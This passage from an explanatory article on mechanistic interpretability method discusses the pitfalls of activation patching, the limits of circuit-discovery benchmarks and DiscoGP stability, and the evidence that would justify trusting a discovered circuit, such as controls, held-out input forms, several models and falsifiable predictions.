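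A researcher now takes a prompt about Peru, with the activation (−1, 0), and a prompt about Japan, with the activation (1, 0). The researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Japan activation into the Peru activation. That component changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, which adds (1, 1) to the Peru activation and produces (0, 1). The model answers "yen", so the diagonal seems to represent the country. But the patch has changed y from 0 to 1, and y plays no part in the model's normal answer.

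Copying the whole activation exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the answer. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most. Directions computed from the difference between two runs are safer, since in this example they would lie along x.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations from their method, distributed alignment search, still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but it doesn't establish that the model normally uses the direction, which a claim about its mechanism requires.

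Patching whole activations can also create a combination that never occurs in a real run, even if each value comes from one. Zero ablation or strongly amplifying a head can move the model even further from its normal behavior. An effect is easier to trust if it appears with several replacement values and stays within the range that ordinary inputs produce.

### What benchmarks can measure

Benchmarks for circuit discovery must define which circuit is correct. Some use compiled transformers that implement a known algorithm, but even then the correct circuit depends on the ablation used. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards circuits that preserve task performance with as few components as possible. They object that this assumes a single minimal core.

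The score is still useful for comparing search methods, but a high score doesn't mean a second run would find the same circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues report that methods which optimise all connections together tend to outperform one-at-a-time searches, and that DiscoGP has the best published results. But in their experiments, different DiscoGP runs found circuits with very few connections in common.

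### Evidence that would justify more trust

A study should report its ablation method, its metric and how much the results vary across individual prompts, then repeat the main result with a second reasonable ablation method and metric. Its controls should include randomly chosen components from the same layers, equal in number to those in the circuit. Patching in both directions and removing groups of heads can reveal redundancy, and repeating the circuit search shows how much of the circuit is stable.

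Held-out inputs should differ in form as well as wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a gradient method to find one GPT-2 circuit from "John and Mary" sentences and another from "Mary and John" sentences, then tested each circuit on both kinds. The first scored 0.12 on its own kind and −0.25 on the other. The second scored −0.12 on its own kind and 0.20 on the other. These scores are so low that each circuit fails even on its own kind of sentence, so a study needs to report results on both kinds.

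Testing several models shows whether a finding describes a solution that models share or only one trained network. The differences between MiniLM and the MonoBERT models suggest that findings about one search model may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where a few heads again wrote directly to the output, but not all of them attended to the names.

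The most convincing evidence is a successful prediction that could have failed. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if their circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. A harder test would be to predict the model's output on an input for which two rival circuits imply different answers.
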